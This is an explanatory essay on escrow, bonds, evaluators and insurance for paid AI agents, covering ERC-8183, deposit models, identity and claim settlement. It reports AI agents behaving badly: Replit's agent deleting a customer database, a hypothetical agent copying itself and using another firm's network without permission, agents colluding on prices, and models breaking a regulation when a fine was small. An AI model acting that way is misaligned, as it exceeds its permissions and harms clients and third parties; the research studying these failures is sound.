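The simulation isn't calibrated to real failure rates. It also lets each client judge an operator by 100 past transactions, a record that a new operator wouldn't have. And it assumes that everyone learns the true outcome of each job, so nobody has to decide whether the agent failed. In practice, both the escrow and the insurance depend on that decision.

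### Choosing and paying the evaluator

Under ERC-8183, the evaluator can be the client, a third party or another smart contract. A client who acts as the evaluator doesn't have to pay a separate one, but can reject good work, keep it and collect the refund. An operator can see who the evaluator is before starting, so it can turn down jobs that the client would evaluate.

A smart contract can act as evaluator when the job has a checkable answer, such as a correctly sorted list. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, tested this with four document tasks on a local copy of Ethereum. They compared three kinds of evaluator with unchanged ERC-8183 escrow code, in scenarios designed to include wrong, missing and late decisions.

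| Evaluator | Bad work paid | Good work paid | Late cases paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides freely | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 12 |
| Must use an objective check | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| Objective check that the operator can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 | 0 of 12 |

The first row shows that the escrow contract doesn't catch evaluators' mistakes. The researchers chose those mistakes, so the result doesn't mean that real evaluators approve all bad work. Adding an objective check stopped payment for bad work, but half the good work still went unpaid, because the operator couldn't start the check if the evaluator failed to. Letting the operator start it solved the problem in these tests.

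A research report or a design has no such check, so someone has to judge its quality. In the *ERC-8183* discussion (2026) on the Ethereum Magicians forum, a developer who had run a similar system since December 2025 wrote that the real complexity was in the evaluator, and that building a reliable one for subjective work had taken many attempts.

Some companies propose using a panel of several AI models. ThoughtProof, which builds such a panel, posted the results of a small test in the same discussion. Three models from different companies agreed on 49 of 50 clear cases but only 40 of 50 borderline ones. ThoughtProof wrote the borderline cases itself and acknowledged that two of the three models were almost equally strict, which makes the panel less varied than it looks. The test also measured agreement, and models can agree on a wrong answer. Sun and colleagues warn that evaluators with the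 same models, prompts or sources may make the same mistakes, so adding more may not help much.

Even a competent evaluator may have a reason to make the wrong decision. The sample ERC-8183 contract can pay the evaluator a percentage of the price, but only for accepting the work. At 5%, the evaluator of the $50 job earns $2.50 for accepting it and nothing for rejecting it. A flat fee for either decision would remove this bias, but the sample code doesn't offer one. The client chooses the evaluator, however, so an evaluator who wants repeat business may hesitate to accept work the client wants rejected.

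An operator could also bribe the evaluator. It stands to gain $47.50 if worthless work is accepted, so it could offer several times the honest fee and still profit. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists bribery among four attacks on evaluators. In the other three, an attacker registers many evaluators to raise the odds that a client picks one, secretly controls both the operator and the evaluator, or inserts a malicious evaluator while the job is being set up on the blockchain.

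Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can accept or reject anything, and for valuable jobs they recommend relying on the evaluator's reputation or requiring a deposit. Reputation is weaker protection if the evaluator can start again under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) makes this argument about agents that sell services. A good reputation brings in more business, but it also increases the amount an agent can steal before abandoning its identity. An evaluator trusted with larger and larger jobs would have the same incentive.

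### Deadlines and delays

Each side can also use the deadline against the other. An operator can take a job and do nothing, which ties up the client's $50 until the deadline unless the evaluator rejects the job early. A short deadline limits this but leaves the evaluator less time to judge the work. If the evaluator runs out of time, the operator can lose its fee for a finished job.

A client can also cause delay. If a job uses a hook, the client chooses it when creating the job, and the hook can block acceptance until the deadline, when the client becomes entitled to a refund. Crapis and colleagues deliberately prevented hooks from blocking the refund, which protects the client from a faulty hook but gives the operator no similar protection. The sample contract reduces the danger by accepting only hooks that its administrator has approved.

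The designers of an escrow system must choose what happens to the payment if the evaluator doesn't respond. A participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion argued that payment should go through by default, because disputes ought to be rare and the system should handle the usual case efficiently. Under that rule, an evaluator could no longer deprive the operator of its fee by not responding, but a client who failed to check the work in time would pay for it however bad it was.

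Rejection is final in ERC-8183, so an operator can't fix a small mistake and resubmit. The client has to create and fund a new job instead. Another participant proposed letting a rejected job return to the funded state, so that the same operator could revise the work or a different one could try.

### Results that appear late and work that is half done

Some results appear long after delivery. A tax return may look fine until the tax authority questions it months later, and the client can't know how well an investment will perform on the day the agent buys it. Holding the fee until the results are known would protect the client, but the operator would have to work for months without pay.

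A participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion suggested splitting an investment into two linked jobs, one to open the position and another to judge or close it later. The operator could receive part of the fee after each job. The current standard doesn't link jobs, so the parties would have to enforce the link through a hook or a separate agreement.

Purchases that an agent makes for its user raise a different timing problem, because the seller often has a deadline of its own. An airline may hold a seat for a few hours, for example. If the escrow period ends first, the buyer could take the money back just as the airline issues the ticket. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, avoid this with three deadlines:

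t(issue) + M < t(escrow) ≤ t(seat) − δ

The seat hold ends at *t(seat)*, and the buyer can reclaim the money starting at *t(escrow)*. The booking software must not request the ticket after *t(issue)*. *M* is the time needed to complete the payment on the blockchain, and *δ* allows for differences between clocks.

The authors set *δ* at 30 seconds and expect *M* to be under five minutes. If the seat hold ends at 18:00:00, the escrow must end by 17:59:30, and a booking system that allows the full five minutes must request the ticket before 17:54:30. If the payment arrives too late, the buyer gets the money back and the company running the payment system owes the seller. The authors work for XDC AI, which would run the first version, and have not yet published measurements from it.

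Unfinished work is another problem for ERC-8183, because the evaluator can only release the whole payment or refund all of it. If the agent merges 80% of the duplicate records correctly, neither result seems fair. The parties could divide the $50 job into five $10 jobs, each covering a fifth of the database. The operator would then get $40 for the finished parts, and neither side would risk more than $10 at a time. But they would need five evaluations, and a task such as writing a single program may be harder to divide.

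Mohammadkhani and colleagues allow partial refunds after payment, with the amount set by the seller's own rules. For example, an airline might refund a ticket minus a cancellation fee. This works when the seller published those rules before the sale, but it helps less when a client thinks a report is only half as good as promised.

### Card disputes and final payments

With escrow, disputes over who gets the money are settled before the operator is paid, whereas disputes over card payments usually happen afterwards. A cardholder can ask the bank that issued the card to reverse a charge, for example because the goods never arrived, and the seller can contest the reversal with evidence under the card network's rules. An operator paid by card therefore risks losing money it has already received.

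Card payments also have a step that resembles escrow. A seller can have a payment authorised when a customer orders and collect the money once the order ships. Mohammadkhani and colleagues consider this sequence of authorisation, collection and refund the right model for agents' purchases. They object to cards because a payment company has to hold the money and only sellers with an account at such a company can take part.

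Stablecoin payments usually can't be reversed this way. x402, a payment protocol that Gatta and colleagues date to May 2025, lets an agent pay for data or computing power as part of an ordinary web request. Under its basic scheme, a payment is final once it has gone through, and the buyer gets a refund only if the seller chooses to send a new payment. That is reasonable for a request that costs a fraction of a cent, but it makes buying a $500 flight much riskier.

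Changing the order of payment and service doesn't remove the risk. Sun and colleagues ran x402's standard software and deliberately made payments or services fail at awkward moments. When the service ran before the payment settled, the seller did the work without being paid in both test cases. When the buyer paid first, the seller always got its money, but the buyer received nothing in either test case. Retrying the request didn't restore the service.

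An operator paid through ERC-8183 is more certain to keep the money than one paid by card, because nobody can take the payment back through the contract once the evaluator accepts the work. The client has less protection if a fault appears a week later. Mohammadkhani and colleagues try to restore some of that protection with a refund period of at least 30 days by default. Refunds would come first from the seller's account, then from money held back from the seller's earlier sales, and finally from a common pool. After the refund period ends, the seller may still owe the buyer money under consumer law, but the buyer has to pursue it outside the system.

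None of these arrangements would recover the $5,000 lost with the customer database. An escrow refund or a successful card dispute returns at most the $50 the client paid.

When an agent makes the purchase, the parties may also dispute whether the user authorised it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent create signed records of what a user allowed an agent to buy. Verifiable Intent shows the payment details to the payment network and the order details to the seller. Hua, Peng and colleagues describe both as authorisation systems that don't handle escrow or compensation themselves. A signed record could show that the client let an agent spend $50 on cleaning up a database, but someone would still have to judge whether the agent did the job properly.

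## Bonds: deposits an operator can lose

An escrow refund could return the client's $50 but not the $5,000 spent rebuilding the customer database. A large enough bond could cover that loss, and it also gives the operator a reason to prevent it. The strength of that incentive depends on the size of the deposit and how likely the operator is to lose it.

### How large the deposit has to be

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic rule in his 1968 work on crime. Someone who cares only about money obeys a rule when the expected penalty is larger than the expected gain from breaking it. For a bond, the condition is

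p × B > G

Here *p* is the chance that the operator loses the deposit after misconduct, *B* is the sum it forfeits and *G* is what it gains. Suppose an operator could make $900 by billing a client for tests that its agent never ran. The deposit has to be larger than $3,000 if the chance of losing it is 30%, and larger than $9,000 if the chance is 10%.

The value of *p* depends on whether someone notices the breach and can then prove it under the bond's rules. If clients notice 60% of breaches and can prove half of those, *p* is 30%. Better evidence can reduce the deposit needed. If logs let clients prove every breach they notice, *p* would rise to 60% and a deposit of just over $1,500 would be enough.

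Wrongful forfeitures increase the deposit needed to deter misconduct. If an honest operator has a 5% chance of losing its deposit by mistake, misconduct adds only 25 percentage points to the risk, so the deposit has to exceed $3,600 instead of $3,000.

A fixed forfeiture also does little to limit how bad a breach gets, because an operator that has already overcharged a client enough to lose the whole deposit forfeits nothing more by overcharging further. Similarly, in Joseph Harrington's 2005 model of price-fixing cartels, fixed fines alone don't change the price a cartel settles on, while damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) applies this result to AI agents that set prices. A bond can work like damages if the forfeited sum grows with the measured harm, but only up to the size of the deposit.

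In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed bonds to deter misconduct by officials who might take bribes, such as police officers. A recruit would put up a bond on joining, receive interest on it while in the job, and lose it if dismissed for misconduct. The interest would compensate honest officers for what they could have earned by investing the money elsewhere.

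### Operators too poor to pay damages

A court can order an operator to pay damages, but it can't collect money the operator doesn't have. An operator with $2,000 in assets and an agent that could cause $50,000 of damage can lose at most $2,000, so it has too little reason to spend money on preventing the larger loss. Lawyers call such an operator judgment-proof. *How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, points out that the people behind an agent may also be dead, hard to locate or outside the court's jurisdiction.

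A deposit paid in advance solves these problems up to its amount. If the operator has put up $20,000, the victim can recover that much without finding the operator or its bank account. Recovering the other $30,000 is as uncertain as before. If the agent harmed several people, they have to share the deposit.

An operator with $2,000 can't post a $20,000 deposit by itself. It needs a guarantor or an insurer, and if nobody will back it, it can't offer the service. A deposit requirement therefore keeps out some honest operators along with the reckless ones.

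*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes how, under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. The paper suggests that courts could likewise seize the operating funds of an AI agent whose owner has died or can't be identified. But a ship is slow and easy to see, while an agent could move its funds in seconds unless someone else held them as a deposit.

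### When reputation is not enough

An operator with regular customers has something to lose even without a deposit. Gatta and colleagues built a mathematical model to work out when that is enough to keep it honest. In each period, the operator either does honest work for a fee or steals some of the money clients have entrusted to it and starts again with a worse reputation. (The paper calls the decision-maker the agent, but it covers whoever controls the agent and keeps the money.)

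How much business an operator gets depends on its reputation score and on the length of the record behind that score. Five stars from three customers attract less business than five stars from three thousand. The table lists the model's other parts, with values the paper uses in its numerical work. The deposit is written here as *s* and the restart cost as *r*, while the paper uses κ with a superscript for each.

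| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | Business that clients entrust to the operator in one period | At most 1 |
| *θ* | Share of that business the operator can steal | 0.7 |
| *f* | Fee for each unit of business | 0.06 |
| *s* | Deposit for each unit of business | To be found |
| *a* | Opportunity cost: what each unit of deposit could have earned elsewhere in one period | 0.03 |
| *r* | Cost of starting again after a theft, such as setting up a new identity | 0.05 |
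| *β* | Value today of one unit of income in the next period | 0.9 |

Gatta and colleagues first look at an operator that ignores the future. At the highest level of business, stealing stops paying when the deposit reaches what they call the myopic staking threshold:

s = (θ − f − r/v) / (1 − a)

With the values in the table, this is (0.7 − 0.06 − 0.05) / 0.97, or about 0.61. The operator has to deposit about 61% of the business it handles.

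Suppose the operator handles $10,000 per period and has deposited $6,082. If it steals $7,000, it loses the deposit and spends $500 on a new identity, which leaves about $418. If it stays honest, it earns a $600 fee and gives up about $182 that the deposit could have earned elsewhere, which also leaves about $418. A larger deposit would make honesty more profitable than stealing.

A smaller operator can deposit a smaller share of the money it handles, because the $500 restart cost offsets a larger share of what it could steal. By the same calculation, an operator that handles $2,500 has to deposit about 45% of it, and one that handles less than about $780 doesn't need a deposit.

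The formula understates the deposit needed in two ways. It leaves out the cost of doing the work. If honest work costs the operator $200 per period, the deposit has to rise by about $206. The formula also assumes that a thief always loses the deposit. If the chance of losing it were only 50%, the deposit would have to more than double, to over $12,000, which is more than the clients entrust to the operator.

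### What changes when the operator plans ahead

A patient operator also weighs the fees it would give up. With *β* at 0.9, a fee of $600 per period is worth $6,000 in total, counting this period's. Stealing $7,000 and paying $500 to start again nets $6,500, so even this operator steals without a deposit. With *β* at 0.95, the same fees are worth $12,000, so the operator earns more by staying honest.

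A better reputation increases both the future fees and the amount the operator can steal. With *β* at 0.9, each extra dollar of business adds 70 cents to the possible theft but only 60 cents to the value of the fees, so the operator becomes more tempted to steal as its reputation improves. Under the paper's formula, it stays honest up to about $4,460 of business per period and steals above that. With *β* at 0.95, each extra dollar adds $1.20 to the value of the fees, so a better reputation makes honesty more attractive.

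With *β* still at 0.9, suppose the operator that handles $10,000 deposits $1,000. A theft now brings in about $5,550, including a little income under the new name. Honest work is worth $5,700, after subtracting $30 from each fee for the opportunity cost of the deposit. So $1,000 is enough to deter an operator that plans ahead from stealing, compared with $6,082 for one that doesn't.

These figures are for a limiting case in which reputation stays fixed while the operator is honest. Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically, with reputations that rise and fall with the quality of work. The share of possible reputations at which theft was the best choice generally fell as the deposit grew and as the operator became more patient. When they tried deposits of 0, 10, 20 and 30% with slowly changing reputations, the larger deposits eventually removed the temptation to steal at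 every reputation. The simple formula was accurate when reputations changed very slightly each period, but became less reliable as they changed faster.

The researchers chose all the values themselves rather than estimating them from a real market. The model is useful for seeing the direction of each factor's effect, but not for working out how much a real operator should deposit.

### When a larger deposit weakens discipline

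A thief loses the deposit once, while an honest operator pays to keep it locked up every period. Suppose *β* is 0.95 and the opportunity cost, *a*, is 7.5 cents per dollar each period. Each extra dollar of deposit costs the thief $1 but costs the honest operator $1.50 over time. For an operator with a lot of business, a larger deposit therefore makes honesty less attractive compared with theft. If *a* is 2.5 cents, the honest operator pays only 50 cents, and a larger deposit makes honesty more attractive, as intended. A larger deposit has the wrong effect when *a* exceeds 1 − *β*.

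Gatta and colleagues prove, again for the limiting case of the model, that a larger deposit may increase the temptation to steal but never makes stealing the better choice for an operator who would otherwise be honest. The proof assumes that the fee always exceeds the cost of locking up the deposit. If the cost of locking up a very large deposit used up the whole fee, honest work would no longer pay and the result could reverse. The researchers call this over-staking and leave it for future work.

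They suggest paying interest on deposits, as Becker and Stigler proposed, or accepting assets that have few other uses. Such assets may not be worth much to a client, which is a problem if the deposit is also meant to compensate victims.

A large deposit can also lower the quality of honest work. In this model, more business requires a larger deposit, so a good reputation becomes less profitable and the operator puts less effort into earning one. The researchers therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents theft. But their operator loses its deposit only for stealing. A bond that also paid out for careless work would give the operator another reason to make an effort, one the model leaves out.

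### New names for old agents

A bad record has no effect on an operator that can abandon it by taking a new identity. Gatta and colleagues build on Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick's 2001 paper, "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms."

In the $10,000 example, the $500 cost of a new identity replaces roughly $500 of the deposit. If new identities were free, the myopic threshold would rise from $6,082 to about $6,598. If a marketplace raised their cost to $2,000, perhaps by checking each operator's documents, the threshold would fall to about $4,536.

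The model also compares lowering a thief's score with making it start again from nothing. Theft was generally the best choice at fewer reputation levels when the thief had to start again, because it also lost the long record behind its score. A marketplace that only lowers a cheat's rating lets it keep that valuable record.

AI agents make these problems harder because an operator can copy, split or delete them. Arbel and colleagues imagine a home assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. The copies consult other companies' agents, and the home network ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI calls three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody claims the one that approved the connection, so giving that agent a bad rating would not constrain anyone.

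A deposit still works when an operator can change names, because returning under a new name requires putting up new money. The deposit has to stay locked long enough for clients to discover a breach, or the operator can withdraw it first. It also has to grow with the number of copies of the agent or the money they handle. If one $3,000 bond covers a thousand copies, all thousand can break the same rule with only $3,000 at stake. The deposit in Gatta and colleagues' model avoids this because it is a share of the business.

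Linking the agent to a legal person gives victims someone to sue for losses beyond the deposit, and it lets other clients refuse to deal with the same owner under a new name. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the identity checks banks run on customers. They also propose a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AI agents. The company would hold its own assets, and an action would be legally valid only if it came with the company's digital certificate. A court could then trace the action to an owner and take money from the company.

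Two other designs combine identity with deposits. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) links every agent to a responsible person through a chain of ownership. The agents that do the work post deposits, and people set the minimums. *Economic Bonds and Cryptographic Identity as Digital Institutions for AI Agent Governance* (Carroll, 2026) describes a system from Carroll's company, Percival Labs, in which an agent's trust score is tied to a cryptographic key. An established agent can vouch for a newcomer, but it loses money if the newcomer misbehaves.

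Carroll says that nobody can buy a reputation because trust scores can't move from one key to another, but an operator could sell the key itself, and the score would go with it. For the money at stake, his system relies on an advance authorisation to spend from a digital wallet, which is weaker than a deposit if the owner can empty the wallet or cancel the authorisation. Neither paper shows that its arrangement has changed how real operators behave.

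### Accidents and care

In the reputation model, the operator steals on purpose. But when Replit's agent deleted a customer's database, Replit apparently didn't intend it. A bond can help prevent an accident like that only if the operator can make it less likely.

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance each month of deleting data it shouldn't, and the operator loses its bond if that happens. For $200 a month, the operator could run the agent's commands on a test copy first and reduce the chance to 1%. This would lower expected forfeitures by $400 a month if the bond were $10,000, more than the test copy costs, but by only $160 if the bond were $4,000, so the operator would then be better off taking the risk.

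There may be no affordable precaution against the remaining 1%. The bond then compensates the victim but doesn't prevent anything, and the operator will probably add the expected cost to its price. The operator may also stop accepting the riskiest jobs.

Ethereum's validators, the computers that propose and confirm new blocks on its blockchain, are a real example of deposits that can be forfeited, though they aren't AI agents. Each validator needs a deposit of at least 32 ether, and the network takes part of it if the validator signs two conflicting messages. By 2024, when roughly a million validators were active, a few hundred had been penalized this way. Where operators explained the cause, it was usually a mistake, such as running the same validator on two machines at once. The blockchain records the conflicting signatures but not the reason for them, so nobody can count the mistakes and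 attacks exactly from its data alone.

The low number of forfeitures is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the deposits deterred attacks, which may have been difficult or unprofitable anyway. The mistakes are easier to interpret. Some operators lost money even though validator software guards against signing conflicting messages by recording what it has signed. A breach by an AI agent is much harder to establish than a pair of conflicting signatures.

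### How language models respond to penalties

The penalty discussed so far works through the operator, but it might also change the behaviour of an agent that knows about it. Kolt doubted this because AI agents don't value money by default. Arbel and colleagues reply that an agent doesn't need to value money for its own sake. They argue that a capable agent will take a fine into account if it would get in the way of the agent's task, just as it works around slow hardware. Several groups have used simulated money to test how models react to penalties.

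*Breaking the Secret* (2026) comes closest to testing a bond. It studies language-model agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. Each agent puts up an "honesty deposit" and loses it if another agent reports it for secretly cooperating against the rules. The agents colluded every time without a deposit, but a deposit of at least 2,000 units cut collusion to nearly zero in most scenarios. Preventing collusion took larger deposits when the researchers set the models to give more random answers. The game made collusion the most profitable choice without a deposit, so the result mainly shows that the models could follow incentives.

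Fines did much less in the simulated market in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), where a language model acted as a warden and fined other models that kept prices high. The fines had a minor effect on collusion, and with some instructions they didn't help at all. They were generally only a few percent of profits, so they may have been too small. According to the paper, another group found larger improvements in a different market game. Enforcement may also matter more than instructions. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes an experiment in which a rule against collusion was unreliable when it appeared only in the agents' instructions, but worked when the researchers enforced it.

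Results also differ when agents punish one another. In a small preliminary simulation in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), higher punishment costs moved agents towards cooperation. But in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), adding a punishment stage did not increase cooperation at any model size, and some agents punished the largest contributors. The result came from the penalty's cost, not from calling it a "fee" or a "deduction".

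The most detailed study, *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), found that mentioning a penalty can make behaviour worse. It asked twelve models to choose a supplier for a company. The instructions told the models to keep costs down but also included an environmental regulation about using certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Some versions said that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Others described a larger, more likely fine or didn't mention one.

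The table shows how often five of the models chose a certified supplier. In the first two columns of results, the regulation required certification. In the last two, the instructions only mentioned that a regulation existed.

| Model | Required, no fine mentioned | Required, small fine | Mentioned, no fine mentioned | Mentioned, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |
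| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |

The small fine was a poor deterrent because breaking the regulation saved $2,400, and an unlikely fine of $2,400 costs less than that on average. When the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely, Gemini 3 Flash again chose a certified supplier whenever the regulation required one.

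The rule doesn't explain why a small fine was worse than no mention of a fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result with a study of daycare centres by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), in which more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seemed to treat the fine as a price for being late, and the models may have done the same. But the models may have been reacting to weak enforcement more than to the fine. Models given the small fine were also told that audits were unlikely, while those given no fine were told nothing about audits.

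The small fine made no difference to five of the twelve models, which chose a certified supplier every time the regulation required it. The researchers ran each version only 25 times, so the small differences in the table could be due to chance.

Evidence of enforcement had a stronger effect. When the instructions mentioned that another company had been fined, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8% to 92%, even though its own fine was still small and unlikely. An urgent deadline could outweigh the threat of a fine. When the user said the purchase was urgent, none of the twelve models complied more than 9% of the time under the small fine and weaker wording.

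Okamoto and colleagues advise leaving the amount of the fine out of the instructions for models that treat fines as a price. An operator with a bond could do the same and tell its agent only what it must not do. But if the bond is on a public blockchain, an agent with internet access may be able to look up the amount.

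## Deciding a claim: evidence, verifiers and disputes

A bond pays compensation only after someone decides that the agent broke the rule. Two systems from 2026 handle that decision differently. Recourse, published by Bindschaedler and colleagues in September, first tries to repair the damage and then pays for the measured loss that remains. Verifiable agent insurance, built by Hua and colleagues, uses a program to check the agent's log against a rule and pays a fixed sum if the agent broke it.

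### Agreeing on the terms before a deletion

An operator that uses Recourse registers a contract before its agent acts. In the paper's database example, the agent may delete rows from certain tables, and the contract specifies a snapshot for repairs. It also lists the losses it covers, the evidence a claim needs, the deadlines and a formula for the payout. Each claim can pay up to $1,000, and the operator posts a $10,000 bond.

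The payout depends on how many rows the customer loses and how long the database is offline. Suppose the rates are $0.50 per row and $2 per minute:

payout = the smaller of $1,000 and ($0.50 × rows lost + $2 × minutes offline)

The agent deletes 5,000 rows when it should have deleted 50. The operator restores the snapshot, but the 400 rows added after it was taken are lost, and the database has been offline for 90 minutes. The customer gets $200 for the rows and $180 for the outage, a total of $380. Both sides accepted the rates beforehand, so they don't have to argue about what the data was worth.

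Before allowing the deletion, the operator's software checks that it is compensable, meaning that there is a usable snapshot and the loss can be measured. It also checks that the deletion can't affect anything outside the named tables, for example by triggering emails to customers. It then checks that the agreed sources can supply the evidence and that the formula gives an answer for every valid repair result. The bond has to cover the maximum payout for this action plus what earlier actions may still cost.

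### From receipts to a route

When the deletion runs, the software that connects the agent to the database signs an effect receipt, which identifies the data involved and records the time and the hashes of the data before and after. Once someone detects the failure, the repair program runs and signs a recovery receipt, which lists what it restored and what is still missing. Repairing the data before filing a claim reduces the loss and allows the payout to be calculated from a measurement rather than an estimate.

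The receipts and the contract then determine what happens to the claim.

| Finding | What happens |
|---|---|
| Both receipts are sound, the loss is covered and the formula gives a payout | Automatic settlement, unless someone challenges it |
| Evidence is missing or weak, the repair record is invalid, the payout needs judgment or the bond is too small | Arbitration, up to the contract's cap |
| The action went outside its scope, or caused an excluded loss such as a data leak | No payment through Recourse |
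| The contract never met the conditions for admission | No claim under the contract |

A claim can settle automatically only if the database provider signed the receipt or anyone can check the receipt against public data. If only the operator's software signed it, the claim goes to arbitration, because the operator could have forged it. If the customer has no evidence beyond their own account, the contract's default outcome applies.

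Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the routing on nine kinds of fault and one claim without a fault, and every case was routed as they expected. They wrote the router, the conditions and the expected answers themselves, so the test shows only that the software follows its own rules. Two people who labelled the cases from the contract text initially disagreed on two of the ten, a repair that partly failed and a loss above the cap. The final rules send the partial repair to arbitration and exclude the loss above the cap, but the paper's loss calculations treat such a loss as payable up to the cap. At the rates above, a customer who lost 3,000 rows and 90 minutes would have a loss of $1,680. A real contract should state whether that customer gets $1,000 or nothing.

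The researchers also connected Recourse to a real database program, a code repository and a simulated cloud service, all running on one machine. Of 60 attempted actions, the software rejected 19 for exceeding their scope. Repairs removed roughly half the damage from the rest. But the operator's software signed every receipt, so under Recourse's rules none of these claims would have qualified for automatic settlement. For that, a real database host would have to sign receipts in a form the agent's software couldn't forge, which the current software doesn't support.

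### Where the savings came from

In simulated database work, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by 49.8% compared with a system that had only permission checks and local repair. That figure is an average over ten sets of random failures, with a 95% confidence interval of ±12.6 percentage points. The next table breaks down one set of runs with a similar cut. One unit of harm is one deleted row.

| System | Harm from actions that ran | Repaired | Paid from the bond | Uncompensated |
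|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission checks and local repair | 6,796 | 1,796 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Ordinary escrow | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |
| Recourse | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |

Recourse left 2,530 fewer units of harm uncompensated than permission checks and local repair did. Payouts covered 1,198 of these units. Recourse prevented the other 1,332 by refusing to run some actions, so more than half the reduction came from refusals, which a stricter permission system could also make. Payouts alone would have cut uncompensated harm by 24%. The comparison also doesn't count the useful work that the refused actions might have done.

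In the simulation, ordinary escrow did exactly as well as Recourse because both had the same payout rule, bond and failures. The blockchain didn't reduce losses. Its advantages over an account that the operator controls are that the operator can't keep the money after losing a claim, outsiders can challenge claims, and the history survives if the operator goes out of business. An independent escrow company could also stop the operator from keeping the money, if both sides trusted it.

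### When many claims arrive together

A bond smaller than the payout cap can't fully cover a large claim. In the simulation, a bond of half the cap left 6,260 units uncompensated, while a bond equal to the cap left 4,760. When failures were independent, larger bonds didn't reduce the loss further because the cap still limited the payout on each claim. Most of the money in these larger bonds went unused, and the share in use fell from 67% to 3% as bond size increased over the range tested.

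Larger bonds help when claims arrive together, since a $10,000 bond can pay ten claims of $1,000. In the simulation, a bond of ten times the cap fully covered bursts of up to eight failures but fell short when sixteen arrived at once. Recourse's admission rule could prevent this shortfall if the operator counted every unfinished action as a possible claim, because the eleventh action would have to wait. That would protect customers but could slow a busy agent considerably.

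Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a bond at least as large as the cap times the expected number of simultaneous claims, but a bond of exactly that size would often be too small. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 sessions in a month, each with an independent 1% chance of a $1,000 claim, and the operator can't top up the bond until the month ends. A $10,000 bond would cover the expected ten claims, but there is about a 42% chance of more than ten. The operator would need an $18,000 bond to cover every claim in 99% of months.

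Failures of AI agents may not be independent, though. If a model update makes all 1,000 sessions delete the wrong rows, the claims could reach $1 million. An operator is unlikely to deposit that much for an agent of this size, so a bond against a shared fault needs either an insurer behind it or a rule for dividing the deposit among customers when it can't cover every claim.

In verifiable agent insurance, the smart contract sets aside money from the reserve for each claim users file, starting with the oldest. With a reserve of 1 ether and payouts of 0.1 ether, the eleventh claim has to wait until another claim fails or somebody adds money. If a waiting claim succeeds, the user gets the claim deposit back immediately but receives the payout only if enough money becomes available in the reserve.

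### Whether anyone will challenge a false claim

Recourse sends claims on its automatic route to UMA, a service that brings outside facts onto a blockchain. The claimant puts up a deposit and states the loss. If nobody disputes the statement during the challenge window, the smart contract pays. A challenger must also put up a deposit, which it loses if the claim proves valid.

UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters* gives the default dispute window as two hours. It recommends considering a longer one for insurance, where large payouts are rare, claims take thought and a day's delay does little harm. A claim over a lost database fits that description well. For comparison, Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, allows about seven days to dispute a statement about its transactions. The agent can keep working during the window as long as the bond can still cover its next action.

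A challenger who cares only about money will act if the expected reward exceeds the expected loss. Let *b* be the claimant's deposit, *γb* the challenger's deposit, *c* the cost of checking and *p* the chance that the claim is false. In the formula from Bindschaedler and colleagues, a successful challenger wins the claimant's whole deposit, so challenging pays when

p × b − (1 − p) × γb − c > 0

Solving for *p* gives

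p > (γ + c/b) / (1 + γ)

If both deposits are $500 and checking costs $50, the challenger needs to be more than 55% sure that the claim is false. But UMA gives a successful challenger only half the claimant's deposit. The condition is then

p × b/2 − (1 − p) × b − c > 0, or p > (2/3) × (1 + c/b)

With the same $500 deposits and $50 cost, the challenger has to be more than 73% sure. UMA keeps the other half of the loser's deposit so that a dishonest claimant that is about to be caught can't challenge its own claim and recover everything. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest lowering *γ* where few people are watching, but UMA's rules require the challenger to match the claimant's deposit, so *γ* is always 1.

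Challengers can face even worse terms. On the prediction market Polymarket, a challenger stakes $750 to win $250, according to the unofficial Polymarket Guide's *Understanding the Dispute Process*. Even if checking is free, a challenger can expect to profit only if the chance of winning is above 75%.

These thresholds apply to someone who already suspects a claim is false. An outsider deciding whether to check a claim knows only how often claims are false. If a $50 check always reveals the truth and a successful challenge pays $250, checking is worthwhile only when more than 20% of claims are false. Outsiders therefore have little reason to check claims in a system where most people are honest. The operator has more reason, because a successful challenge also saves its bond. For an entirely false $1,000 claim, the operator gains $1,250, so checking is worthwhile if more than 4% of claims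 are false.

A claim that passes because nobody objected may still be false. In the simulation, every inflated claim failed when a challenger was active. When claimants inflated their losses and nobody challenged them, the loss rose about fivefold, from 3,782 units to 18,853.

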